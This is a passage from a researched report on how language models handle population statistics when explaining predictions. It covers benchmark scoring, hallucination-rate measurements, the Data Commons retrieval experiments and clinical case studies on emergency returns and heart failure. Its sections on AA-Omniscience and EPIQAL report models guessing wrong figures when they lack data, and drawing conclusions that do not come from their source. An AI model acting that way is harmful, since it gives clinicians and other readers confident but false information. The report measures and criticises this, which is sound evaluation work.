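where D_model measures the average gap between the model's estimates and the survey's rates, with larger groups counting for more. D_baseline is the same gap for a strategy that requires no knowledge. For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers tried two such strategies and kept the one that came closer to the truth. One answers 50% for every group. The other answers 0% for every group if fewer than half of all people have the outcome, and 100% otherwise. A model gets the full 100 points if its estimates differ from the survey's by no more than sampling error.

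Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of younger adults and 30% of older adults have diabetes, and that the two groups are equally large. Answering 0% for both groups gives errors of 10 and 30 points, an average of 20. Answering 50% for both gives an average error of 30 points, so the baseline is the smaller of the two averages, 20. If a model picks the bands 20–25% and 40–45%, its estimates are taken as the midpoints, 22.5% and 42.5%. Each is off by 12.5 points, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 12.5/20) = 37.5.

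The best models did about that well. They averaged 41 points on the simpler tasks and 33 on the harder ones when asked to state a probability, but only 22 and 17 when the researchers derived the probability from the answer letters. These models were open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters, and the largest was Llama 3 70B. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini beat them on a subset of 63 harder tasks. Someone who knew only the overall rate and gave it for every group would have scored 46 on those tasks. Plečko and colleagues note that if they had used this score as the zero point, every model would have scored close to zero.

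A model that scores worse than the overall rate can still be right about how groups differ. In the diabetes example, giving the overall rate of 20% for both groups scores 50, which beats the model's 37.5. But the model correctly put the older group 20 points above the younger one, while using the overall rate for both shows no difference. A narrative explanation by this model could therefore correctly state that diabetes is more common among older people but get both percentages wrong.

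A newer paper, *Population Fidelity* (2026), found the same pattern when it compared models with a baseline that gives every subgroup the survey-wide average. The models were more accurate than the baseline in only 7 of 164 comparisons, and in 52 their average error was more than twice the baseline's. But in 134 of the 164, they captured differences between subgroups better than the baseline.

Plečko and colleagues tried to correct the percentages of two small models by training them further on short stories, 2,500 for each of two surveys. Each story described a person sampled from the survey, for example a 22-year-old bookstore worker who has never used marijuana. Counting across the stories would have given the right rates, but when the models had to state a probability, the training did not improve either model's score on any of the harder tasks. Larger models or more stories might give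 better results, but a hospital should not assume that a language model trained on its patients' notes has learned how often its patients return.

Web search did not help either in the benchmark's one small test of it. The researchers took 11 tasks on which GPT-4.1 had scored zero, such as marijuana use by age and race, and let it search the web for every question. It scored zero on all 11 again. Plečko and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Perhaps nobody has published the rates for such narrow groups on a page that a search can find, although anyone could compute them from the survey data. The scoring may also hide some progress. Most Americans have health insurance, so answering 100% for every group is a good estimate on the insurance tasks, and a model can improve a lot without beating it.

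### How often current models guess

GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, and what a newer one does when it lacks a figure matters as much as how many figures it has learned. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares AI models, measures this with questions on business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

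so it shows how often a model guesses wrongly among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The questions concern facts in general, not population statistics, and the models answer from memory.

The rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Newer models do not always guess less. In September 2026, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But in November the rate was higher again, at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

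The rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and has a rate of 11%, so it answers 11% of the remaining 42% wrongly, or about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 50% and a net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures imply that it gets about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

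This suggests that, for explanations grounded in retrieved figures, the choice of language model matters most when retrieval returns nothing. Gemini 4 Argon would probably give no figure, while GPT-6.2 Astra would be more likely to supply one anyway. An instruction to use only the supplied sources could change how both models respond, but the test does not measure that.

### The Data Commons experiment

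The most direct comparison of population figures with and without a data source is *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which connected language models to Data Commons, Google's open collection of public statistics. The collection held more than 250 billion data points from bodies such as the United Nations, census bureaus and health ministries, with far more detail on the United States than on other countries. The models are now several generations old, so the error rates are out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it counted copied figures and inferred claims separately.

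The researchers, all Google employees at the time, wrote 101 test queries by hand. Ninety-six concerned public statistics. Some of these needed a single number, such as how many US households include someone over 65, and others needed a comparison, such as whether states that burn a lot of coal also have high rates of chronic lung disease. The other five, including a request for a haiku about data, checked whether the extra training had damaged the models' ordinary abilities.

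Team members did most of the rating, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The raters for one part of the experiment, described next, came from outside the team but had worked with Data Commons before.

### A query beside every number

In retrieval interleaved generation (RIG), the language model writes an answer from memory and attaches a short query to every statistic in it. For example, when it writes that California has about 39 million people, it adds the query "what was the population of california in 2020?" The researchers used about 400 annotated answers to teach this method to two models from Google's Gemma family, with 7 billion and 27 billion parameters.

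Software then picks out the quantity, the place and any operation such as a ranking, matches them to one of a set of fixed templates, and looks up the value in Data Commons. The reader sees the model's number and the database's number side by side, with the source. The lookup works as a fact check and does not affect what the model writes, because the model has already written its own figure.

When the database returned a value, the smaller model's figure from memory was right 4.9% of the time and the larger model's 16.7%. The database's value was right 57.7% of the time for the smaller model and 58.8% for the larger. The published percentages also show how often the model's figure and the database's value were both right or both wrong.

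| | 7B model (366 figures) | 27B model (114 figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Only the database right | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Only the language model right | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

About 7% of the figures fit none of these categories. Replacing the larger model's numbers with the database's would have corrected about half of them and introduced errors into 7%.

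This is a big improvement, but the starting point may be unfairly low. The 5% and 17% describe the models after training, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed that the training made the models state more statistics. They also suspect that it made the smaller model invent more. An untrained model that gave fewer numbers might have got a larger share of them right.

The database of official statistics was often wrong, usually because it returned a sound statistic for a different question. When the software lacked an exact match, it tended to return something loosely related, which accounts for 26.5% of the smaller model's figures and 21.1% of the larger one's. In another 7% of cases, the language model had written an irrelevant query. Similarly, a hospital could ask its database for the return rate after mental health visits and receive the rate after all emergency visits.

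Many of the queries returned nothing, most often because Data Commons did not have the data. The paper reports that 23–24% of queries got an answer, but its counts for the smaller model (366 figures from 793 queries) come to 46%.

RIG also checks only the numbers. One of the training examples compares household incomes in San Francisco ($127,909) and Oakland ($88,614), with a query attached to each figure. It then attributes the gap to San Francisco's thriving technology companies and the expense of living there. No query could have confirmed this explanation, because Data Commons can supply the two incomes but not the reason they differ. The researchers corrected the format of the queries by hand but left the explanation as it was, so the model was trained on an unverified cause alongside the verified numbers.

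### Tables in the prompt

The other method is standard retrieval-augmented generation. A trained Gemma 2 model turned the user's question into as many as 25 simpler ones, each about one quantity in one place. Data Commons returned tables in response, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the tables and the original question and wrote the answer. Some tables covered every US state or 194 countries over many years. The average prompt was 38,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the longest was 348,000.

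The researchers used two sizes of Gemma 2 to write the queries and compared the results with those from Gemini 1.5 Pro on its own.

| | 9B query writer | 27B query writer | Gemini without tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated figures that were right | 98.6% of 210 | 98.9% of 190 | 39% of 28 |
| Inferred claims that were right | 71.9% of 82 | 76.4% of 123 | – |
| Inferred claims that were wrong | 6.1% | 19.5% | – |
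| Inferred claims without support in the data | 22.0% | 4.1% | – |

In total, about 5 of 400 copied figures were wrong (roughly 1%), while 52 of 205 inferred claims were wrong or unsupported (roughly 25%). The exact ratio is uncertain because these claims come from only 24 answers in one version and 29 in the other, and several bad inferences may come from the same answer. But chance or generous raters are unlikely to explain a gap this large, since the same people judged both kinds of claim.

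The 99% and 39% must rest on different checks, because Gemini on its own had no table to compare its figures with. With the tables, raters checked each figure against the table that the system had retrieved, so the 99% measures whether figures matched their source, not whether they were true. The lookup software was the same as in RIG, where it often returned a related statistic instead of the right one. If it did so here, Gemini could copy an irrelevant number correctly and the rater would still mark it as accurate. The 39% is also imprecise, because it is 11 figures out of 28. It is safe to conclude that Gemini copies figures far more accurately than it recalls them, but not that 99% of the figures correctly answered the users' questions.

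Most of the bad inferences were unsupported with the 9B query writer but wrong with the 27B one, even though Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the answers in both versions. The total share of bad inferences hardly changed (28% and 24%). Different tables may have led to different mistakes, or raters may have distinguished "wrong" from "unsupported" inconsistently. The total is therefore more reliable than either part.

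### Why inferring is harder than copying

To copy a figure, a language model only has to find the right cell in a table and repeat it. Making an inference takes an extra step, which went wrong in different ways in the paper's two examples of failure.

In one example, Gemini inferred from a median age of 35 that the place had a large population of young professionals and families. A median of 35 means only that half the residents are younger than 35 and half are older.

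| Age | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 20% | 45% |
| 25–34 | 30% | 5% |
| 35–44 | 30% | 5% |
| 45 and over | 20% | 45% |

Exactly half of the residents of each town are under 35, so both towns have a median age of 35. The median doesn't show that 60% of the people in Town A are between 25 and 44, compared with 10% in Town B, which might have a big university and many retirees.

Even in Town A, ages alone would not support the claim. "Professionals" describes jobs, "families" describes households, and "large" implies a comparison with other places. Gemini had to add all of this from what it had learned about towns with a median age of 35 in general. The sentence could well be true, since most towns probably look more like Town A than Town B. That is also why a language model would be likely to write it and a reader would not question it.

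Census bureaus also publish age bands, occupations and household types, which could have settled the question. But the system sent all of its queries before Gemini started writing, so Gemini could not retrieve more data when it used the median to describe the residents.

In the paper's other example, a list of the top five countries omits one that belongs there. The prompt contains all the necessary data, and the correct answer is not in dispute. The difficulty is comparing nearly 200 rows without losing track, which a sorting program does instantly and perfectly. More data would not help and might hurt by making the table longer.

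Developers can avoid this second kind of mistake by doing the calculation before prompting the language model. For the emergency patient, software could calculate the percentage of the cohort with fewer than four recent visits and put it in the prompt. The model would then copy that figure instead of making a risky guess from the average about how unusual four visits are. The Data Commons results suggest that models rarely make mistakes when copying figures.

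### Do newer models infer better?

In the more recent *EPIQAL*, Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) also compare the two skills. They wrote multiple-choice questions about 500 research articles on neglected tropical diseases and gave 15 language models the relevant article with each question, so the benchmark tests reading rather than unaided knowledge. The article states the answer to one set of questions, while another set requires the model to combine several findings. A model scores on a question only if it selects all the correct options and no others.

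When the models answered without first reasoning step by step, 14 of the 15 scored lower on the inference questions than on the other set. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, the best on both sets, fell from 92.8% to 81.8%, and GPT-5-mini fell from 90.5% to 53.3%. Only the small Mistral 7B rose, from 72.2% to 78.9%. Asking for written reasoning first helped many of the models and raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's inference score to 86.8%.

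Part of this gap comes from the test's design. The inference questions had about five options on average, against about three for questions with a stated answer. Wei and colleagues also rewrote inference questions that a panel of language models had found too easy, but did not do this for the others. The gap therefore does not measure how much harder inference is in general. The 15 models also do not include the strongest ones of late 2026, which may well infer better.

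Some models, including GPT-4o-mini, which scored only 22.2% on inference, often chose the right conclusion and then added a wrong one. A narrative explanation makes a similar error when it follows a sound comparison with a second conclusion that the data does not support.

The researchers also tested the models without the article. On the inference questions, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini did hardly any better with the correct article than with the question and options alone. Either the wording revealed the answer or the models relied on what they had learned in training, and the researchers could not tell which. But on questions whose answers were stated in the article, scores fell almost to zero when the researchers replaced it with an unrelated one. So a model may take its facts faithfully from its source and still draw its conclusions from elsewhere, and a reader who checked the facts and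 found them all correct would have no reason to suspect it.

### Where the other questions were lost

The 99% for copied figures applies only to answers that contained figures from Data Commons. These were the answers to 24 of the 101 test queries with the smaller query writer and 29 with the larger one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues recorded one reason for each failure. The following counts correspond to their published percentages for the larger query writer.

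| What went wrong | Queries lost | Queries left |
|---|---|---|
| (All test queries) | – | 101 |
| The query was not about public statistics | 8 | 93 |
| Data Commons did not have the data | 31 | 62 |
| The query writer asked incomplete or incorrect questions | 22 | 40 |
| The lookup software misunderstood the questions | 5 | 35 |
| Gemini did not use the tables it received | 6 | 29 |

The order of the rows is a simplification, since a query could have failed for more than one reason, but the table still shows how often each condition for using a fact was met. Data Commons had the data for 62 of the 93 relevant queries, or 67%. The system retrieved it for 35 of those 62, or 56%, and Gemini used it in 29 of those 35, or 83%. The 1% error rate in copying is negligible compared with these losses.

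Without any tables, Gemini 1.5 Pro stated statistics in only 9% of its answers and otherwise kept to general descriptions, so the 72 remaining answers did not necessarily contain many invented numbers. Adding tables made Gemini's figures more accurate and increased their number from 28 to about 200, which also gave it more figures from which to draw conclusions. The paper does not report how many inferred claims Gemini made without the tables, so it cannot show whether retrieval reduced or increased the number of bad inferences.

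### From experiment to public service

In September 2025, Google released a server that lets AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in several steps) query Data Commons directly. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. A hosted version followed in February 2026, so developers no longer had to run the server themselves. Shah presents the server as a way to reduce hallucinations in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (2025), but gives no accuracy figures.

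The new design could fix some of the 2024 failures. An agent can first query which health data exists for Africa, then use the reply to request particular figures, and try again if a result is not what it needs. The Gemma query writer had one attempt and never received the results, which may explain many of the 22 queries lost to incomplete or incorrect questions. The agent could also retrieve an age breakdown before describing a town's residents. It still could not retrieve data that Data Commons does not hold.

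The first application was a tool for the ONE Campaign, an organization that works for investment in health and jobs in Africa. The tool searches tens of millions of data points on how countries pay for health care. Shah suggests using it to find the countries that rely most on foreign money for health "and are therefore most vulnerable to aid reductions." Software can rank countries by their reliance exactly, but their vulnerability is an inference, much like the one from a median age of 35. A country that gets most of its health budget from abroad may have several dependable donors, or a government that could make up the loss, and the ranking does not account for either.

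## Case study: emergency returns explained with cohort statistics

The emergency department study behind the running example avoids most of the losses in the Data Commons experiment, because software computes the population figures in advance and puts them in every prompt. Ahmed and colleagues used the records of 42,464 visits by 27,904 adults to the emergency department of an academic medical center in the American South between 2018 and 2022. All the patients had a mental or behavioral diagnosis. Raters found no error in 99 of 100 explanations, but this is weaker support for cohort statistics than it seems, given what they compared.

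### What "low risk" means here

The predictor is XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it. Its inputs include vital signs, insurance, time of arrival and recent visits. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, sorted free-text notes on smoking, housing and other circumstances into categories. Adding these as inputs raised the predictor's AUC from 0.74 to 0.76. An AUC of 0.76 means that, given one random visit that led to a return within 30 days and one that did not, the predictor assigns the higher risk to the visit that led to a return 76% of the time.

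Out of 1,000 visits, 266 lead to a return. The predictor labels about 129 visits high-risk, and about 90 of those lead to a return. That is 70% of the visits it flags (its precision) but only 34% of all returns (its recall). Of the 871 visits it does not flag, 176 (20%) also lead to a return. A "low-risk" patient is therefore only somewhat less likely to return than the average patient, and an explanation that lists reassuring features without giving the 20% could make the patient seem much safer than they are.

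### Four inputs and no search

This study uses "document retrieval" to mean the structured prompt described earlier, which contains cohort statistics, ranked SHAP values, risk cut-offs and the patient's own data. There is no search, so the study does not test whether one would have found the right figures. The language model is meant to use these inputs to write, for example, that four visits in two months is "substantially above the cohort average (1.03 visits)."

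The comparison of visits holds up well. Visit counts cannot be negative, so the average limits how many of the cohort could have made four or more visits, though it does not show exactly how unusual four visits are. If more than 26% had made four or more, those patients alone would have pushed the average above 1.03, since 0.26 × 4 = 1.04. So at least 74% had made fewer than four. A prose explanation could still easily misstate the average, because the records are of visits rather than people. Someone who came ten times counts ten times, so the average person in the cohort probably made fewer than 1.03 recent visits.

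Other comparisons work less well. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Machine Learning Interpretability and Predictive Performance* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a low-risk patient whose hour and day of arrival were close to the population averages. An average hour means little, because arrivals at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. average to noon. Even a patient who was average in every respect would not obviously be at low risk, because more than a quarter of the cohort returned.

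Ahmed and colleagues write that the language model "does not generate or infer new clinical insights" and only rephrases what it receives. But they also want the narratives to link arrival time and other factors to established medical knowledge. None of the four inputs contains that knowledge, so any such link has to come from the model's training.

### What 99 out of 100 shows

A medical student and a graduate student in clinical informatics independently checked 100 randomly selected explanations against the patients' records, the SHAP rankings and the cohort statistics. They looked for factual errors, conflicts with medical knowledge, contradictions within the text and misreported SHAP values. They reported only one error, a risk factor given as 92 instead of 93, and considered it minor.

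With one error in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The department had about 8,500 such visits a year, so if it explained every prediction, it could produce anywhere from two or three flawed explanations a year to about 460.

The raters' agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Ahmed and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 1.0, the highest possible value. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

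κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of explanations on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each reported an error. Both raters found the same error, so pₒ is 1 and kappa is 1, but that score depends on a single explanation. If one rater had overlooked the 92, they would still have agreed on 99 of the 100 explanations, but kappa would have been 0, because a rater who reported no errors would have agreed with the other 99% of the time by chance.

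Both raters gave 99 out of 100 on all four dimensions, which is odd because a wrong number should lower only the score for factual accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues state elsewhere that every explanation was clinically valid and matched the SHAP rankings. The raters may have made one overall judgment per explanation, which the researchers then entered four times. If so, the four scores amount to a single measurement of reliability.

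Llama 3 put patients' home environment in the right category only 63% of the time. The raters were supposed to check the 100 explanations against the original notes. If just ten had mentioned home environment, three or four should have conflicted with the notes, but the raters reported no conflicts. Perhaps the explanations rarely mentioned home environment, or the raters compared them with the processed categories, in which case they would have accepted Llama 3's misreadings as facts about the patients.

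The low error rate for figures is consistent with the Data Commons results, in which Gemini copied about 99% of figures correctly. However, about a quarter of Gemini's inferred claims were wrong or unsupported, while the raters here found no faulty inferences. The task here is easier, because the language model mostly compares one patient with one average at a time. But the raters did not count inferred claims separately, and they judged medical claims partly by plausibility, so they could have accepted a conclusion that went beyond the data if it sounded right.

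The study's main limitation is that Ahmed and colleagues did not test a prompt without cohort statistics. A prompt with only the SHAP values and the patient's data might have produced as few errors or fewer, since it would have contained fewer numbers to copy. The statistics might still have made the explanations more useful, but the study did not measure how the explanations affected clinicians' trust or decisions. A fair test would give the same language model the same patients with and without the cohort statistics. In a related paper on critical care, *Enhancing large language model clinical support information*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) regard it as uncertain whether a language model's clinical advice improves when the model receives a predicted risk and SHAP values.

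The preprint presented the result as "99% accuracy" in its abstract and called the raters experts. The 2026 article omits the figure from its abstract and describes the raters' actual training.

### A figure that should raise suspicion

The fact-checking instructions give raters a sample claim to verify, "92% of patients with elevated heart rate return within 30 days." The claim is not a finding, and Ahmed and colleagues do not report that any explanation contained it. It is a good exercise because the study's own figures are enough to test it.

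A fast heart rate, or tachycardia, appears in 14.62% of the visits. If the sample claim were true, 10,000 visits would divide as follows.

| | Visits | Returns | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast heart rate | 1,462 | 1,345 | 92% |
| No fast heart rate | 8,538 | 1,315 | 15% |
| All visits | 10,000 | 2,660 | 26.6% |

If the claim were true, a nurse who flagged patients only for a fast heart rate would have a precision of 92% and a recall of about 51%, compared with the predictor's 70% and 34%. Heart rate is one of the predictor's inputs, and one split in one tree could encode the nurse's rule. XGBoost is very unlikely to have missed a pattern this strong, so the claim is almost certainly false for this cohort.

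Research on other emergency patients supports the same conclusion. Hodgson, Poterack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Vital Signs and Process Outcomes in Emergency Department Patients*, examined about 94,000 visits by adults who went home from an Arizona emergency department. Of those with a fast heart rate, 4.07% returned within 72 hours, compared with 3.40% of the others, making a return 1.2 times as likely. In *Predicting 72-hour and 9-day return to the emergency department using machine learning*, patients who returned within 72 hours had an average heart rate of 87.2 on arrival, compared with 84.5 for those who did not return early. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with overall and high-risk return visits to the emergency department*, tracked heart rate during 39,138 visits and did not find it among the significant predictors of a return.

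None of these studies is limited to mental health patients, and all use a much shorter period than 30 days, so their rates do not apply directly. But if a fast heart rate also made a return 1.2 times as likely in the cohort of Ahmed and colleagues, about 31% of patients with a fast heart rate would return, not 92%.

Matching numbers against a source might not catch such an error. If someone had miscalculated the rate, or computed it from a dozen unusual patients, the cohort table would contain 92% and the sentence would match its source. The figure is also arithmetically possible, since 92% of 14.62% is 13.5%, well below the 26.60% who returned. Comparing the rate with the predictor's performance exposes the error. Software could run this check on every return rate before it enters a prompt, and flag for human review any single factor that seems to outperform the whole predictor.

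### When missing data becomes a trait

Many patients' notes lack usable information about daily life. Exercise is categorized as "Unclear/Other" in 60.35% of visits, and home environment in 69.02%. Ahmed and colleagues report that these "Unclear/Other" categories are among the inputs with the largest SHAP values. A language model that receives "home environment: unclear" with a positive SHAP value could easily write that the patient's unclear living situation raises the risk. A reader would picture someone without a stable home, when in fact nobody recorded where the patient lives.

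Checking facts against the record does not prevent this misreading, because the record contains the word "unclear." The raters' instructions even list "Home environment unclear" as an example of a feature to confirm.

The gap may still help predict returns. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that staff who do not ask about exercise may work in busier settings or see sicker patients. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* attributes similar gaps at a French hospital to lack of time, discomfort with the questions, and doctors not realizing that social factors matter. According to *Recording of wider determinants of health in UK primary care*, British practices are unlikely to record such details unless they directly affect a patient's care, and some patients prefer not to share them. An empty field can mean that the doctor was short of time, that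 the patient chose not to share the information, or that the patient was healthy.

As a remedy, Ahmed and colleagues describe splitting each input that is missing in more than 60% of cases into two. For exercise, one new input records whether anyone documented it, and the other gives the level where it is known. They expect this to stop SHAP from attributing risk to missing data. Splitting can't fully prevent that, because the predictor may still rely on whether the information exists, and SHAP should then assign a value to that input. The advantage is a clearer label, since "exercise not documented" is harder to mistake for a habit than "unclear exercise."

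The published results may well come from the original models, without the split. "Unclear/Other" still appears among the top SHAP inputs, which should not happen if the researchers replaced it. The preprint does not mention a split, yet its main performance table matches the later one to two decimals for all five types of predictor.

Missing data also distorts the cohort statistics. The sample statistic for the prompt is that 35.52% of the cohort reports current tobacco use, but tobacco use is unclear for another 34.07%. Among visits with a known status, the rate is 35.52 / 65.93, or 54%, which is a majority. Excluding visits with unknown status also raises the recorded rate of homelessness from 3.21% to about 10%. Patients with known status may not be typical, so 54% is not necessarily the true rate of tobacco use. An accurate explanation would give the share with no information next to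 the rate, and would state that missing information affected the prediction.

### Retrieving a group of similar patients

All the comparisons so far use fixed averages for the whole cohort. For a patient with four recent visits, a clinician might prefer to know what happened to similar patients. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, proposes a system that returns a group of similar patients with every prediction, along with the group's size and outcomes.

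The system first learns to sort past patients into a fixed number of cohorts. Membership is a matter of degree, so a patient might belong 80% to one cohort and 20% to another. The similarity of two patients i and j is

s(i, j) = Σ_c π(c | i) × π(c | j)

where π(c | i) is the degree to which patient i belongs to cohort c, and the sum runs over all cohorts. If a second patient belongs 70% and 30% to the same two cohorts, their similarity is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. With a third patient who belongs 10% and 90%, the first has a similarity of only 0.26. Training places similar patients close together in an index. For a new patient, the system finds the nearest past patients, identifies the cohort most of them belong to, and reports how its members fared. A language model can then put the summary into prose.

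In Zheng's example, the clinician learns that 78% of 412 similar patients developed a condition within 48 hours. The clinician could then ask how many of them were taking drugs that harm the kidneys, or how they responded to extra fluids. The clinician could also narrow the group, for instance to patients with at least moderate kidney disease, and get a new rate about as quickly as a database query runs. These answers would not be available from an average in a fixed prompt or from a retrieved guideline.

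Narrowing the group makes the reference class problem visible but doesn't solve it, because someone still has to decide which similarities matter. A clinician could even make the problem worse by adding conditions until the rate agrees with a first impression. Each added condition also leaves fewer patients in the group and makes the rate less certain, so Zheng wants the system to flag a case for the clinician's own judgment when the group is too small.

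Zheng argues that the group is the explanation, unlike a SHAP value, which is computed after the prediction. This holds only if the prediction comes from the group. Zheng also allows the system to show the group beside a separate risk score, and the example replaces a score of 0.83 with the group's 78%. Nothing about the 412 patients would explain why the predictor's estimate was five points higher.

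Faults in the records also affect the retrieved groups. If the system sorts patients partly by what staff failed to write down, it may group people who share only incomplete notes. Zheng calls for checking for such patterns before training, and acknowledges that a group's outcomes show association, not causation. For example, a high rate could reflect how doctors treated those patients.

The proposal is a perspective paper and does not test the whole design experimentally. Zheng illustrates it with four medical applications and proposes five hypotheses for others to test. One is that predictions are less reliable for patients with few close matches. Another is that clinicians make better decisions in uncertain cases when they see a patient group and its outcomes than when they see only a score. Zheng specifies a randomized study to test this second hypothesis and would consider it refuted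 if the clinicians' confidence or decisions did not improve.

### Similar patients as supporting evidence

*Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jeon, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACER, a system that uses a language model to predict deaths and hospital readmissions. TRACER also retrieves similar patients but gives them a smaller role. The prompt contains the patient's likely course of disease, passages from clinical notes and information on the five most similar patients. The system measures similarity by the overlap in recent diagnoses, procedures and drugs. If two patients share four of the seven items that appear in either record, their similarity is 4/7, or 0.57.

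Jeon and colleagues call the similar patients "auxiliary context" and want predictions to rest mainly on the patient's own history, so that the language model does not simply copy the others' outcomes. But removing the five similar patients from the prompt reduced the share of deaths that TRACER predicted from 71% to 50% on one hospital dataset, and the share of readmissions from 78% to 70%. Using more than five made the mortality predictions worse.

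Giving a language model five similar patients may help it predict outcomes, but five is far too few to support a rate in an explanation. If three of the five had died, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. The experiments also offer little guidance on which patients to show. When Jeon and colleagues compared three ways of choosing similar patients on a second dataset, prediction scores differed by less than one percentage point. Sets of patients that lead to equally good predictions could still give a clinician different impressions of what usually happens to such patients.

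## Case studies: explanations built on clinical thresholds and guidelines

Cohort statistics cannot show whether a reading is dangerous, so developers also use published thresholds and guidelines. *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (Chari, Acharya and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt. The researchers used a model that estimates a patient's risk of developing chronic kidney disease within a year of first being diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Interviews suggested that less experienced primary-care physicians would benefit most from extra context, so the researchers tried to answer the questions these physicians might ask.

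Chari and colleagues used language models to find answers to 175 questions of five types in the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline. They singled out BERT and SciBERT, older models that select a passage from a document instead of writing new text. Because the passage comes directly from the guideline, it can't contain an invented figure, though it may be irrelevant. The researchers concluded that these models could extract "some relevant explanations." A dashboard showed the extracted answers beside the predictions for 20 prototypical patients, and a panel of four medical experts found the added context valuable. This result came from themes in the panel's discussions, and the study did not measure decisions, so it is better evidence that clinicians want such material than that it helps them.

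The predictor's only inputs were each patient's earlier diagnoses, age group and sex. One sample question is about the patient's A1C, a measure of blood sugar, at the time of the prediction. The answer could matter a great deal for treatment, but it can't explain the prediction because A1C wasn't an input.

### NEURON's five kinds of evidence

Chandrasekaran and colleagues let the language model write its own text and gave it much more information to use. Their data cover 13,659 intensive care stays by patients with acute heart failure, 2,103 (15%) of which ended in death.

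They first used the SNOMED CT vocabulary to improve the predictor itself. They used software to turn each admission's codes into a list of 32 numbers and a count of broad categories, then added both to the 18 clinical inputs. Across four types of predictor, the AUC rose from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77. The best, an XGBoost model, reached 0.77, but at its cut-off it identified only 18% of the patients who died.

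Nobody could describe the 32 numbers in clinical terms, so the explanation combines them into a single factor. The narratives mention inputs that account for 94% of the total size of the SHAP values, excluding the 32 numbers. An explanation can therefore score well without describing part of what improved the predictor. A stricter measure counts an input only if the narrative gives its name, value and direction of effect. By that measure, the narratives covered 72% of the required inputs.

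The prompt contains the SNOMED CT text, the clinical notes, the threshold table, the inputs with the largest SHAP values and the patient's measurements. Ordinary code writes the parts that list the SHAP effects and the measurements, including whether each measurement crosses its threshold. The language model then writes a paragraph interpreting all of this together, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues found this paragraph hard to control.

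One of their rules forbids any mention of SHAP or the predictor's internal mechanics. This spares readers some jargon, but when the sample interpretation opens with several risk factors that "collectively elevate their mortality risk," readers can't tell whether these factors raised the predictor's output or actually make the patient more likely to die.

### Abnormal and typical at once

Some of NEURON's thresholds fit its patients poorly. The table below compares seven of them with the averages in the heart failure data. Diastolic pressure is the blood pressure between heartbeats, the anion gap is a blood measure that rises when acids build up, and PTT is the time blood takes to clot in a laboratory test.

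| Measurement | Threshold | All patients | Survivors | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest oxygen saturation (%) | 91 or below | 90.1 | 90.5 | 87.7 |
| Lowest diastolic pressure (mmHg) | below 50–55 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 41.1 |
| Age (years) | 65 or above | 69.7 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| Highest anion gap (mmol/L) | 16–18 or above | 16.1 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| Lowest PTT (seconds) | above 37 | 37.5 | 36.8 | 40.9 |
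| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 130 or above | 85.9 | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Respiratory rate (breaths per minute) | 30 or above | 20.4 | 20.3 | 21.4 |

An oxygen saturation of 90.1% is abnormal by the threshold but exactly average for the cohort. So is a diastolic pressure of 44.7, which is well inside the range that the table labels "critical hypotension." Even the survivors' averages cross both thresholds. If the diastolic readings follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 11.6, about 68% of all patients fell below 50 and 81% below 55. The oxygen readings don't allow the same estimate. Saturation cannot exceed 100%, so a few very low readings can pull the average down, and most patients may have stayed above 91%.

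A narrative could include a warning of critically low blood pressure that would also apply to at least two-thirds of the cohort, most of whom survived. Such a reading may have little effect on the prediction, since in the simplest linear case a feature at its average has a SHAP value of zero.

The heart rate threshold of 130 beats per minute has the opposite fault. Even the patients who died averaged only 89. A patient at 120 would be two standard deviations above the cohort's average, but a narrative that relied on the threshold would not describe that heart rate as high.

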